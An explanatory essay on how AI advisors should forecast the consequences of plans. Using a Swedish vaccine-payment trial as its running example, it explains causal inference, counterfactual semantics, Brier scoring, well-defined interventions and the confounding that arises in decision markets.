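# How AI advisors should answer "what happens if we do X?"

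## What the question asks and the concepts needed to answer it

Governments, firms and individuals increasingly ask AI systems what would happen if they adopted a plan. An *advisor* is an AI system that predicts the consequences of plans it does not itself carry out. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that asks the question and chooses the plan. Suppose a regional health authority asks an advisor what happens to vaccination uptake if it pays residents 200 kronor each. The authority is fictional, but researchers have run a very similar experiment in Sweden, and its results include many different numbers that could seem to answer the question.

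Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), randomly assigned 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 to six groups. They promised one group 200 kronor (about 24 US dollars) for getting a first dose within 30 days of the vaccine becoming available to them, and offered a control group no payment. Sweden's public health agency then matched the participants to national vaccination records, so the results don't rely on self-reports. Within the 30 days, 71.6% of the control group and 75.6% of the group promised money got vaccinated.

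Decision-makers already ask AI what would happen if they took a particular action. In September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a system of 32 AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The announcement includes no evidence on how accurate the assessments are. In autumn 2025 the US pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Simile, the startup that builds these simulations, claims 85–99% accuracy, but that figure comes only from the company.

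AI forecasts are appealing partly because most plans have never been tested in a trial. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, points out that decision-makers often have no experimental evidence, and that an AI forecast then only has to improve on the guess a person would otherwise make.

### The parts of the question

The authority's question sounds complete. Here are five things it could mean, with the number that the Swedish trial gives for each.

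| What the authority might want to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of people get vaccinated within 30 days if we pay? | 75.6% |
| How much does paying add, compared with sending reminders only? | 4.2 percentage points (4.0 before statistical adjustment) |
| How much does it add, compared with persuasion exercises? | 3.1 points |
| How much does it add to the share who intend to get vaccinated? | 3.7 points |
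| How much does it add to the share who click through to booking information? | 4.9 points |

Some of the differences come from the *plan*. "Pay 200 kronor" doesn't specify who pays, when the offer arrives, or whether residents who already have a dose get the money too. In the Swedish trial, researchers made the offer just as vaccination opened to each age group. Campos-Mercade and colleagues warn that people may react differently to a government's offer, and that an offer late in the rollout may reach a more reluctant group. They tested only one amount, so the trial cannot show what 100 or 500 kronor would do.

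The *baseline* is the alternative that the plan is compared with. For the authority, it might be doing nothing, sending reminders, or spending the same effort on persuasion. Everyone in the Swedish control group got two reminders, so the 4.2 points are a gain over reminders. Using a baseline of no reminders would have changed the result little, since another group without them did about as well as the control group. Using persuasion as the baseline made more difference. Three groups did short exercises, such as listing four people who would benefit from the participant's vaccination, and the payment added 3.1 points compared with those groups taken together.

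A plan can seem to work or fail depending on which *outcome* is measured. Participants who wrote down arguments for vaccination became 2.7 points more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but their actual uptake rose by only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a case from 2014, when the UK Ministry of Justice handed much of the probation service to private companies and paid them by results, forecasting £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which more than offset the gain. Even a correct forecast of the share who reoffended could have given the minister very little information about crime.

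Probation also shows why an answer needs a *time horizon*. Reoffending data take two years to arrive, so any verdict after six months would have been a guess. With vaccination, a payment might only bring forward the vaccinations of people who would have come anyway, in which case the gain would shrink as the weeks pass. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found similar effects at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, which counts against that explanation for the first seven weeks. The effect on later doses is still uncertain, because people who were paid once may hold out for money the next time.

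The answer may also depend on *who will hear it*. A forecast on the front page might sway residents, but one that stays in the director's office cannot, so the two may need different numbers.

Vivalt had to settle most of these points to test AI forecasts at all, and turned the published plans of economic trials into questions that specify the intervention, the treatment arm (which version of it a group receives), the outcome, the sample, the time period and the unit. Vivalt still dropped 1,549 of the 3,068 questions paired with a usable result, because the question and result did not match closely enough. The questions do not specify an audience, and did not need to, because the trials were over before the models made their forecasts.

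### Adoption, consequences and recommendations

"Will the authority pay?" is a question about the authority's budget, its politics and the mood of its board, while "What happens if it pays?" is about residents. An advisor could be good at answering one and poor at the other. As an invented example, suppose an advisor gives a 30% chance that the authority adopts the payment, and a 60% chance that uptake passes 75% if it does. The chance that both happen is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A board member who mistakes this 18% for the plan's chance of success would badly underestimate the plan, because the 18% includes the chance that the authority never adopts it. If the authority does adopt it, the chance is 60%.

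Psychologists who study thoughts about what might have been distinguish the same two quantities. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) cites a measure that multiplies the likelihood of the "if" by the likelihood of the "then". The paper also distinguishes predicting what will happen from explaining why something happened. Explanation involves a *counterfactual*, a supposition contrary to known fact. In one experiment the paper describes, ball A knocks ball B through a gate, and the viewer judges A's role by imagining the scene without A. The authority may want such an explanation next year, once it has paid and the figures are in. Before the decision, the advisor has to predict, because there is no actual result to compare with.

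A recommendation requires value judgments as well as a prediction. Imagine 100,000 eligible residents, again an invented figure, who respond exactly as the Swedish participants did. The authority pays 75,600 of them a total of 15.12 million kronor and gains 4,000 vaccinations, at 3,780 kronor for each extra one. Whether that is worth the money depends on what else the authority could do with it and how much the authority values a vaccination. Campos-Mercade and colleagues note that the payments pass from government to citizens, so the cost to society is much lower than the total paid out. They also state that their results do not settle whether paying people is ethically permissible. The Emirati advisors both assess impact and make recommendations, and a minister who disagrees with a recommendation would want to know whether the disagreement is about the forecast or the values.

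Other AI tools in government do neither job. *Before It Goes Public* (GovTech Singapore, 2026) describes an app that tests draft announcements on simulated citizens to find possible misunderstandings. The agency says the app is not meant to predict public opinion. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a tool that finds and synthesises published evidence, with 40 pilot users at the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. Either tool could inform a forecast of what a payment would do, but an official would still have to make the forecast.

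### Conditional and interventional probability

A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as "uptake passes 75% within 30 days". An "if" question involves two such numbers, which can differ.

The invented table below describes an earlier campaign among 1,000 residents, in which clinics offered money mostly to the young.

| | Offered money | Of these, vaccinated | Not offered | Of these, vaccinated |
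|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 400 | 256 (64%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 30 and over | 100 | 84 (84%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 380 (76%) |

The *conditional probability*, P(Y | X), is how likely Y is among the cases in which X occurs, whatever brought X about. Here Y is vaccination and X is an offer of money. Within each age group, the probability of vaccination is four percentage points higher among residents with an offer than among those without one. But across all residents, it is 0.68 with an offer and 0.76 without. These overall figures, in the bottom row, make money seem to put people off because young people got most of the offers and were less inclined to get vaccinated in the first place.

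A *causal diagram* shows the problem by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from age to offer, from age to vaccination, and from offer to vaccination. Because age affects both offers and vaccinations, the two would be linked even if the money had no effect. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

The *interventional probability*, P(Y | do(X)), is how likely Y is if someone brings X about from outside, leaving the earlier causes of X as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the do-operator, the "do" in this notation. On the diagram it means erasing every arrow that points into X, setting X to the chosen value, and letting the rest run as before. If everybody gets an offer, age no longer affects who gets one, and the population is still half young and half older:

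P(vaccinated | do(offer)) = 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.74

P(vaccinated | do(no offer)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70

So the intervention adds four points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of eight. The conditional figure weights the age groups by their shares among people with offers (80% young), and the interventional figure weights them by their shares of the whole population. The correction works only because the table records age and, by stipulation, nothing else affects both offers and vaccination. An unrecorded common cause would make it wrong, and the decision-maker's private reasons for adopting a plan can be such a cause.

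### Potential outcomes and treatment effects

Another notation gives each resident two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what the resident does if the plan goes ahead, and Y(0) is what the same resident does under the baseline. Each outcome is 1 if the resident gets vaccinated and 0 if not. The *treatment effect* for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 for someone the money persuades, −1 for someone it puts off, and 0 for everyone who would act the same either way. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because only one of the two outcomes happens for each resident.

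Average effects are easier to estimate. A random draw decides who receives the offer, so age, income and temperament have no influence on who gets it. The draw carries out the kind of intervention that the do-operator represents in notation. The two groups then differ only by chance and in the offer of money, so the gap of 4.0 points between 75.6% and 71.6% estimates the *average treatment effect*. With 1,131 people in the paid group and 2,778 in the control group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points.

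An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different people. Four points could mean that money persuaded 4% of people and deterred nobody, or that it persuaded 10% and deterred 6%. The second is plausible because critics of vaccine payments had argued that offering money signals danger or crowds out the wish to protect others. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found similar effects across social groups, but comparing group averages can't show how many people were put off.

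### Grading a forecast

An advisor is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability should occur. The same idea applies to ranges. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain a trial's result 80% of the time. Anyone can check this by counting how many results fall within the model's ranges.

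An advisor can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose that five of ten plans succeed. An advisor that gives every plan a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. A second advisor is also calibrated but far more useful, because it gives an 80% chance to five plans, of which four succeed, and a 20% chance to the other five, of which one succeeds.

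The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates them. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the advisor gives a probability of 0.7 that uptake will pass 75%, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if uptake does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over the ten plans, the advisor that always says 50% averages 0.25 and the more discriminating one averages 0.16.

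Squaring has a purpose. Suppose the advisor really believes 0.7 and considers announcing 0.9 to sound decisive. Its expected score for honesty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and for the exaggeration 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, an advisor that believes q and announces p expects a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the announcement can change only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. A *proper scoring rule* is any way of grading forecasts under which honesty earns the best expected grade, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Plenty of natural-looking rules fail this test. Without the squaring, an honest 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a flat announcement of certainty only 0.30, so the rule would train an advisor to overstate.

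The proviso about the outcome is also needed because the algebra holds q fixed while p varies. If announcing 90% would itself bring residents to the clinics, q changes with p, and the advisor may expect a better score from a number it would not have believed before announcing it.

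## Which hypothetical world the answer describes

People can use a Brier score to grade an answer only once they agree which situation the answer describes. That is harder with an "if" question than with an ordinary forecast, because many different situations would count as the authority paying. It might pay in a quiet autumn or during an outbreak, in cash or as a tax credit, and uptake could differ each time. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for deciding which situation an "if" describes, but the rules sometimes give different results.

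### Nearest worlds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic difficulty in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains it with an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true when the match is dry and the room has oxygen. The sentence mentions neither fact, so listeners have to carry them over from the actual situation. They can't carry over every fact, because one is that the match is unlit. Keeping only the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match doesn't help either, because listeners would already need to know what would happen to identify those facts.

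Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis answered with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. On their accounts, "if X were done, Y would happen" is true when Y happens in the nearest worlds where X is done, meaning those most like ours. Stalnaker assumed a single nearest world, while Lewis allowed ties and required Y to happen in all the tied worlds. Anyone can check the answer against the uptake figures only if the authority does go on to pay, because the nearest world where it pays is then the actual one.

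Adding a detail to X can reverse the answer, because it changes which hypothetical worlds are closest to the actual one. "If the authority paid, uptake would rise" may be true while "if the authority paid and the clinics ran out of vaccine, uptake would rise" is false. An answer that is correct for the plan alone may not be correct for the plan with a complication added.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as likeness between worlds. Lewis at first relied on an everyday sense of overall similarity, and Kit Fine found a counterexample in 1975. In it, President Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" is plausibly true. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch looks far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. The authority's question would get the wrong answer for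 the same reason, because a world where it offers the money and a computer fault blocks every message is more like today's than one where thousands of people change their minds.

Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for how close a possible world is to the actual one. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is maximizing the region of space and time that matches actual history exactly, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Rough similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. Under this ranking, a world with the short circuit is more distant than one without it, because it requires an extra small violation and gains only rough similarity.

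When an outcome is uncertain, several worlds may tie for nearest, with uptake passing 75% in only some of them. On Lewis's account, "uptake would pass 75%" and "uptake would not pass 75%" are then both false. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary "would" statements are false, because there is almost always a tiny physical chance of a freak result. An advisor can avoid this problem by including the probability in the answer, as in "if the authority paid, there would be a 60% chance of uptake passing 75%."

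### A cautious authority

Now suppose that the authority is cautious and has only ever paid residents during a dangerous outbreak. The uptake figures below are invented.

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| No outbreak | 72% | 76% |
| Outbreak | 84% | 88% |

There is no outbreak this week. If the authority pays this week, does the answer include an emergency?

In one world where the authority pays, history runs exactly as it actually did until the board meets, and then a few members vote out of character. In another, the board is as cautious as ever, but an outbreak began a month ago. Lewis's ranking puts the first world nearer to the actual one because it matches actual history for a month longer, and a longer match outweighs a small violation of the laws of nature. Uptake in the first world is 76%.

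Someone who knows that the authority pays only in emergencies could reason instead that if it paid, there would have to be an emergency, and uptake would be 88%. This is *backtracking*, reasoning from X to what must have happened earlier to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a thrill-seeking friend who sits on the edge of a roof but has no wish to die. "If your friend were to jump, they would fall to their death" sounds right when the speaker holds the past fixed. But "if your friend had jumped, they would have made sure there was a net" also sounds right, because the speaker revises the past to explain the jump.

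English grammar gives a partial clue to which kind of reasoning a speaker intends. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. We use the "didn't" form to draw conclusions from what we know, and usually use the "hadn't" form to describe how events depend on one another. A journalist who has no outbreak data can therefore correctly say, "if they pay this week, uptake will reach about 88%." The director, who knows there is no outbreak and is thinking of breaking the habit, should expect 76% uptake if the authority were to pay.

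With future plans the two forms are much closer. According to the philosopher Keith DeRose, "if it pays" and "if it were to pay" differ in meaning only in that the second must not rest on backtracking. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* disputes both this and his claim that people deciding what to do must never rely on backtracking. In any case, an advisor can't safely infer the meaning from the verb. People sometimes use even "hadn't" sentences to report what the evidence suggested, and Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't mark the distinction in their grammar.

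The choice of reading matters for the director's decision, because comparing 88% with today's 72% would attribute 16 points to the payment when it adds four. The other twelve come from the outbreak, which paying doesn't cause, though evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether people making a choice should ever consider what it is evidence of but doesn't cause. The answer should include the outbreak if the plan itself mentions it. For example, "Pay whenever there is an outbreak" is a standing policy, and the right comparison for it is 88% with 84%.

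### Past decisions

A year later the board may want to know what would have happened if it had decided otherwise. Lewis's ranking can have trouble with this kind of question, as a puzzle from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems obviously true, but it is true only if the coin still lands heads when you bet. How the coin lands is a particular fact from after the decision, and Lewis's ranking gives such facts little or no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of these cases.

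Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals gives the natural answer. It uses a *structural model*, a set of equations that each calculate one variable from its causes. The bet does not cause the coin to land one way or the other, so changing the bet does not change how the coin lands.

Take an invented winter in which there was an outbreak, the authority paid, and 85% of residents got vaccinated. The board asks what uptake would have been without the payment. The model has two equations, in which payment and outbreak are each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

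payment = outbreak

uptake = 72 + 4 × payment + 12 × outbreak + u

The term u covers everything else about that winter, such as the weather and the clinics' opening hours, and averages zero over many winters. Pearl's three steps are as follows.

1. *Update on the evidence.* With both an outbreak and a payment, the model gives 88 + u. Actual uptake was 85, so u was −3. Perhaps snow closed some clinics.
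2. *Change the mechanism.* Delete the equation that ties payment to outbreaks and set payment to 0. The outbreak and the snow stay as they were.
3. *Predict.* Uptake would have been 72 + 0 + 12 − 3 = 81%.

Someone who backtracked would keep the payment equation, infer from the absence of a payment that there had been no outbreak, and arrive at 69%.

A question about next winter requires less information than one about last winter. The advisor can't yet observe next winter's snow or its effects, so it averages over what might happen. With a 10% chance of an outbreak, expected uptake is 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 88 = 77.2% if the authority pays and 73.2% if it doesn't. For this calculation, the advisor needs to know what the intervention does and how likely the various conditions are. For last winter, it also needed the facts of that winter and an equation accurate enough to recover u from them. Critics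 of this approach doubt that anyone can explain what the equations mean without relying on other counterfactuals, which would bring back Goodman's circle.

Questions about individuals are harder still, and even a perfect trial may not settle them. Suppose the board wants to know whether a resident who received the offer and got vaccinated did so because of the money. At the Swedish trial's rates, about 756 of 1,000 people with an offer get vaccinated, and about 716 would have done so without it. If the money put nobody off, it persuaded 40 of the 756, or 5%. But if it put off all 244 people who stayed unvaccinated, it must have persuaded 284 others to produce the same total, or 38% of the 756. The trial's averages are consistent with any share between 5% and 38%.

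*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) makes the same point with an imaginary dinner of the gods, where 7 of the 10 guests who had ambrosia fell ill and 1 of the 10 who had nectar did. If everyone had had nectar, only 2 of the 20 would have fallen ill instead of 8, so 6 of the 8 cases, or 75%, were excess cases. The share that ambrosia caused could be higher, because it might also have protected someone. In the resident's case, the money did not cause her vaccination if she had booked her appointment before the offer arrived and would have kept it without the money.

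### When "pay" means several things

The equations treated payment as either made or not made, but a real authority has to choose how to pay. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán warned against skipping this step in a 2016 article, *Does water kill?* People die from drowning and from dehydration, so the question in the title has no definite answer until someone specifies how much water, how it is taken, over what period and compared with what.

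Hernán and Robins give a fuller example, in which a man gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has none before 50 if he gains it by eating more. "What happens if he gains 20 kilograms?" therefore has two answers, and Hernán and Robins consider the effect of the weight gain undefined until someone specifies how he gains it. Eating more and exercising less are *versions of treatment*, different ways of doing what the question describes as one thing.

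Accurate studies of the same policy can disagree if the policy was delivered in different ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that paying people 200 kronor in cash at the clinic raises uptake by six points, while paying it as a tax credit the following year raises uptake by one. A region that pays 60% of its residents in cash and the rest by tax credit will find an effect of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 points. A region that pays only 20% in cash will find an effect of 2 points. Both can truthfully report their result as the effect of paying 200 kronor. Hernán and Robins give a surgical example, in which two trials follow the same protocol in identical populations. Almost nobody dies in the trial that sends the riskiest patients to the most experienced surgeons, but many high-risk patients die in the trial that ignores experience when it assigns surgeons.

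The philosophical and statistical accounts differ on plans that could be carried out in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spain wants to stay out of the Second World War but would rather join the Axis than the Allies. It sounds true that if Spain had joined either side, it would have joined the Axis, because it does so in all the nearest worlds where it enters the war. By the same reasoning, "if the authority paid in cash or by tax credit" would describe whichever method its finance office is more likely to choose. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, treats instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue" as having a range of outcomes unless someone adds further assumptions. For the payment, the range would be one to six points. The first approach gives a single figure, which is more convenient but depends on the advisor's guess about the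 finance office, and the authority may not know the advisor has made one.

A precise plan can still lack relevant data. If a protocol requires surgeons who have done at least ten transplants, and every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine, no patient in the records received the treatment the protocol describes. The analyst then has to assume that the extra experience makes no difference to the outcome. An advisor that uses the Swedish trial to forecast the effect of a tax credit makes a similar but less plausible assumption, because a promise of money next year may be a much weaker incentive than a promise of money now.

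Nobody can specify a plan completely. Hernán and Robins ask only that interventions be "sufficiently" well defined, meaning that any remaining vagueness wouldn't affect the outcome. A study of running needn't say whether people go clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction is irrelevant, although later research could prove them wrong. VanderWeele (2018), in *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes a formal test, which an intervention passes if it fixes a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, for each individual. "Pay 200 kronor" fails that test for anyone who would come for cash but ignore a tax credit.

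### Causes nobody can manipulate

Some epidemiologists and philosophers think that this demand rules out too much. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, note that researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively. If researchers had studied only causes they could already change, they would have had less reason to look for such a drug. The three also see no natural limit to the demand. If "obesity" is too vague because people can lose weight in different ways, so are "exercise", "running" and even "sprinting", until someone has compared 100 metres with 200. In other cases the means hardly matter, as with drugs that lower blood pressure through quite different mechanisms but bring broadly the same benefits.

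Part of this dispute rests on a misunderstanding. VanderWeele and others replied that an intervention has to be well defined, but that people need not be able to carry it out. Hernán and Robins agree, citing genetic variants, whose effects made sense before anyone could edit a gene. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al.*, accept that the theory doesn't logically require feasibility, but object that it leaves the notion of an intervention entirely unclear. The endless-specification objection also has some merit. Experts can declare the direction of running irrelevant only because they already have beliefs about what affects health, so they need some causal knowledge before they can ask a well-defined causal question.

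Pearl rejects the demand. He defines do(obesity = x) to mean that nature sets obesity to x by the smallest possible change and leaves everything else intact, so the definition doesn't include the means. He compares obesity with tyre pressure, which nobody can change without changing the temperature, volume or amount of gas. It still makes sense to say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Such knowledge is useful because it applies to many plans. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a government could conclude that neither cigarette taxes nor school lessons against smoking would reduce cancer rates.

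Suppose the authority asks what would happen to vaccination if residents' trust in vaccines rose by ten points. Trust, like obesity, is a state and not an action, but Pearl's approach still gives the question a meaning. The answer could save money, because if trust had no effect on vaccination, the authority could drop every plan meant to work by raising trust. Even if the effect were positive, the authority could not infer from it what a particular campaign would achieve. Doctors who phoned their patients to build trust, for example, would also be reminding them to book, which could itself raise vaccination.

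The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pressed this objection against Pearl, arguing that a real policy may change many things besides its target, some of them unforeseen. Pearl answered that his methods can also evaluate such compound interventions, provided the model includes them. So on his view too, answering a question about a plan requires a description of what the authority will actually do. Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote a distinction that fits both positions, between one notion of cause for designing a policy and another for identifying the problem to solve. The first notion applies to an authority asking about 200 kronor, because it is designing a policy.

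### What to fix before asking for a number

Hernán and Robins recommend describing the *target trial*, the randomised experiment that would answer the question if someone could run it. The description specifies who is eligible, what each group receives, how people are assigned to groups, which outcome counts, when follow-up starts and ends, and which groups to compare. Writing it can reveal that a planned analysis is absurd. For example, simply comparing death rates among obese and non-obese 40-year-olds corresponds to a trial that makes obese people thin overnight, which no doctor could do.

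A trial protocol may still leave out details that matter when a public body acts openly. The table gives two readings of each detail that "if we pay 200 kronor" leaves unspecified.

| Detail | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The regional authority | Researchers, as in the Swedish trial |
| How | Cash at the clinic for a first dose | A tax credit the following year |
| When | This October, with no outbreak | During an outbreak |
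| Announced to whom | Every unvaccinated resident, by text message | Only people who have already come to a clinic |
| Compared with what | The same messages without an offer of money | No messages at all |

Using the first reading throughout, the authority could ask: "If we text every unvaccinated resident aged 18 to 49 on 1 October, with no outbreak under way, and offer 200 kronor in cash at the clinic for a first dose, what share will get one within 30 days? What would the share be if we sent the same texts without the offer?" The question has to specify whether there is an outbreak, because in the cautious authority's figures an outbreak changes uptake by twelve points with or without the payment. It can omit details that nobody expects to change who comes, such as the font on the clinic's posters.

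## What adopting a plan causes and what its adoption reveals

A question can specify every detail of the payment and still get a misleading answer, because an authority's decision to adopt a plan is also evidence of its reasons. The cautious authority paid only during outbreaks, so any payment meant there was an outbreak. Most decisions depend less strictly on circumstances, which makes the problem harder to notice.

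Suppose, again with invented figures, that uptake this season is equally likely to be normal or in a slump. The authority can tell which from its booking data, but the advisor can't. Paying raises uptake by five points in both cases, and the authority is more likely to pay in a slump.

| | Chance that the authority pays | Uptake without payment | Uptake with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 0.8 | 50% | 55% |
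| Normal | 0.2 | 70% | 75% |

The authority pays half the time overall (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), and most of those payments come in slumps. If the advisor learns only that the authority has paid, the probability of a slump rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it learns that the authority hasn't paid, the probability falls to 0.2. Expected uptake is therefore

given payment: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59%

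given no payment: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66%

If someone brings the payment about from outside, the probability of a slump stays at 0.5, and the figures become

under do(payment): 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 75 = 65%

under do(no payment): 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60%

Payment raises uptake by 5 points, yet uptake is 7 points lower when the authority pays than when it doesn't. The 12-point difference arises because payment is evidence of a slump. A slump is 60 percentage points more likely given payment than given no payment, and it lowers uptake by 20 points, which accounts for the difference (0.6 × 20 = 12).

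The economist Robin Hanson calls this gap between conditional and causal estimates *decision selection bias*. It arises when a decision rests on information the forecast lacked, and is a form of confounding. Unlike age in the earlier table, the common cause is in the authority's booking data, which the advisor can't see.

Someone who knows only that the authority will pay, such as a clinic manager ordering vaccine, should still forecast 59%. But a board that compared 59% with 66% when deciding whether to pay would reject a payment that works.

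### Bets on what a decision would bring

Much of the argument about this bias concerns *decision markets*, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless the decision-maker chooses a given option. Hanson described them in 1999 as a way to inform decisions. He later proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which citizens vote on what counts as success and the government adopts whichever policies the markets rate as most likely to achieve it.

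Imagine a contract that pays $1 if uptake passes 65%, with a refund if the authority doesn't pay residents. A trader who buys it at price p expects a profit of

P(payment) × [P(uptake passes 65% | payment) − p]

because a refund brings neither gain nor loss. The trader breaks even when p equals the conditional probability, so that is where competition pushes the price.

Some supporters treat this number as the one a decision-maker needs. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) discusses Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary. After a new scandal, the market probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in the second probability by the 0.87 rise in the first implies that the party's chance of winning would be about 10 points lower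 if he stayed in. The post acknowledges that this assumes the news didn't change the party's prospects in other ways, and recommends refundable contracts as a cleaner way to get the two conditional probabilities. But even accurate conditional probabilities can lead to the wrong decision, as the slump figures of 59% and 66% do.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) showed that this can happen even when every trader knows that the decision has no effect. In its example, American voters set up a market to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the state determines whether the attack happens, regardless of who wins.

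| | Number of states | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 4 | 2 (attack in 1) | 2 (attack in 1) |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 3 | 1 (no attack) | 2 (no attack) |
| All | 7 | 3 (attack in 1) | 4 (attack in 1) |

The probability of an attack is 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win, so the market favours Bush. But the probability would be 2/7 whichever candidate voters intervened to install. Bush looks safer only because he wins more often in scenarios where rebels have removed Kim.

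One reader objected that the bias disappears if everyone knows Kim's fate before the election, because the probability is then 1/2 for both candidates or 0 for both. Anders_H replied that the problem arises because traders buy contracts before they know Kim's fate, and the election takes place after it has become clear.

A decision can also reveal what the decision-maker is like. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight discussed a play-money market on Manifold. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the zone's own danger probably explained the gap. But declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks, such as sending tanks. The 18% estimate would then overstate the risk created by the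 no-fly zone itself.

### The two coins

Anders_H's remedy was for the government to commit in advance to following the market, so that only the prices could influence the decision. In 2025, Dynomight published a sharper critique of futarchy, with a thought experiment that applies to this remedy.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone knows it. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance of always heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which way B always lands. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

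Before the reveal, B has the lower chance of heads, so a decision-maker would want its contract to trade at 59 cents. But consider what happens to someone who buys it at price U:

- With probability 0.59, B turns out to be all heads. Its price rises above A's 60 cents, the organiser flips it, and the buyer gets $1.
- With probability 0.41, B turns out to be all tails. Its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the buyer gets U back.

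The fair price satisfies U = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U, so U = 1. The buyer can't lose, because the market cancels the bet exactly when it would have lost.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, works through the same case while allowing for mistakes. Suppose that after the reveal the organiser flips the wrong coin with probability α. The fair price is then the probability that B is all heads, given that the organiser flips it:

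U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

With a 5% chance of a mistake, the price is 96 cents, and with a 10% chance it is 93 cents. It falls to 59 cents only when the chance of a mistake, α, reaches 50%, because the reveal then has no influence on the choice.

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the experiment. Coin B's price quickly rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. That price would fit a 14% chance of a mistake under the formula. Another user set up more markets on the prices of both coins to try to close the gap, but it stayed wide.

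By the close, everyone knew which kind of coin B was, so the prices did reflect what a flip would do, as Dynomight acknowledged. Someone who used the closing prices would have chosen the better coin, but acting two days earlier would have led them to pick the slightly worse one.

The newsletter compares the experiment to gerrymandering, which is a real danger but takes deliberate design. It lists three special features of the experiment: traders knew the exact odds, the organiser revealed one option's nature before the market closed, and the market itself made the choice. The exact odds aren't essential, since the same reasoning works with a rough guess. The timing of the reveal matters most, and similar timing is common outside experiments, because boards often learn things between reading a forecast and voting.

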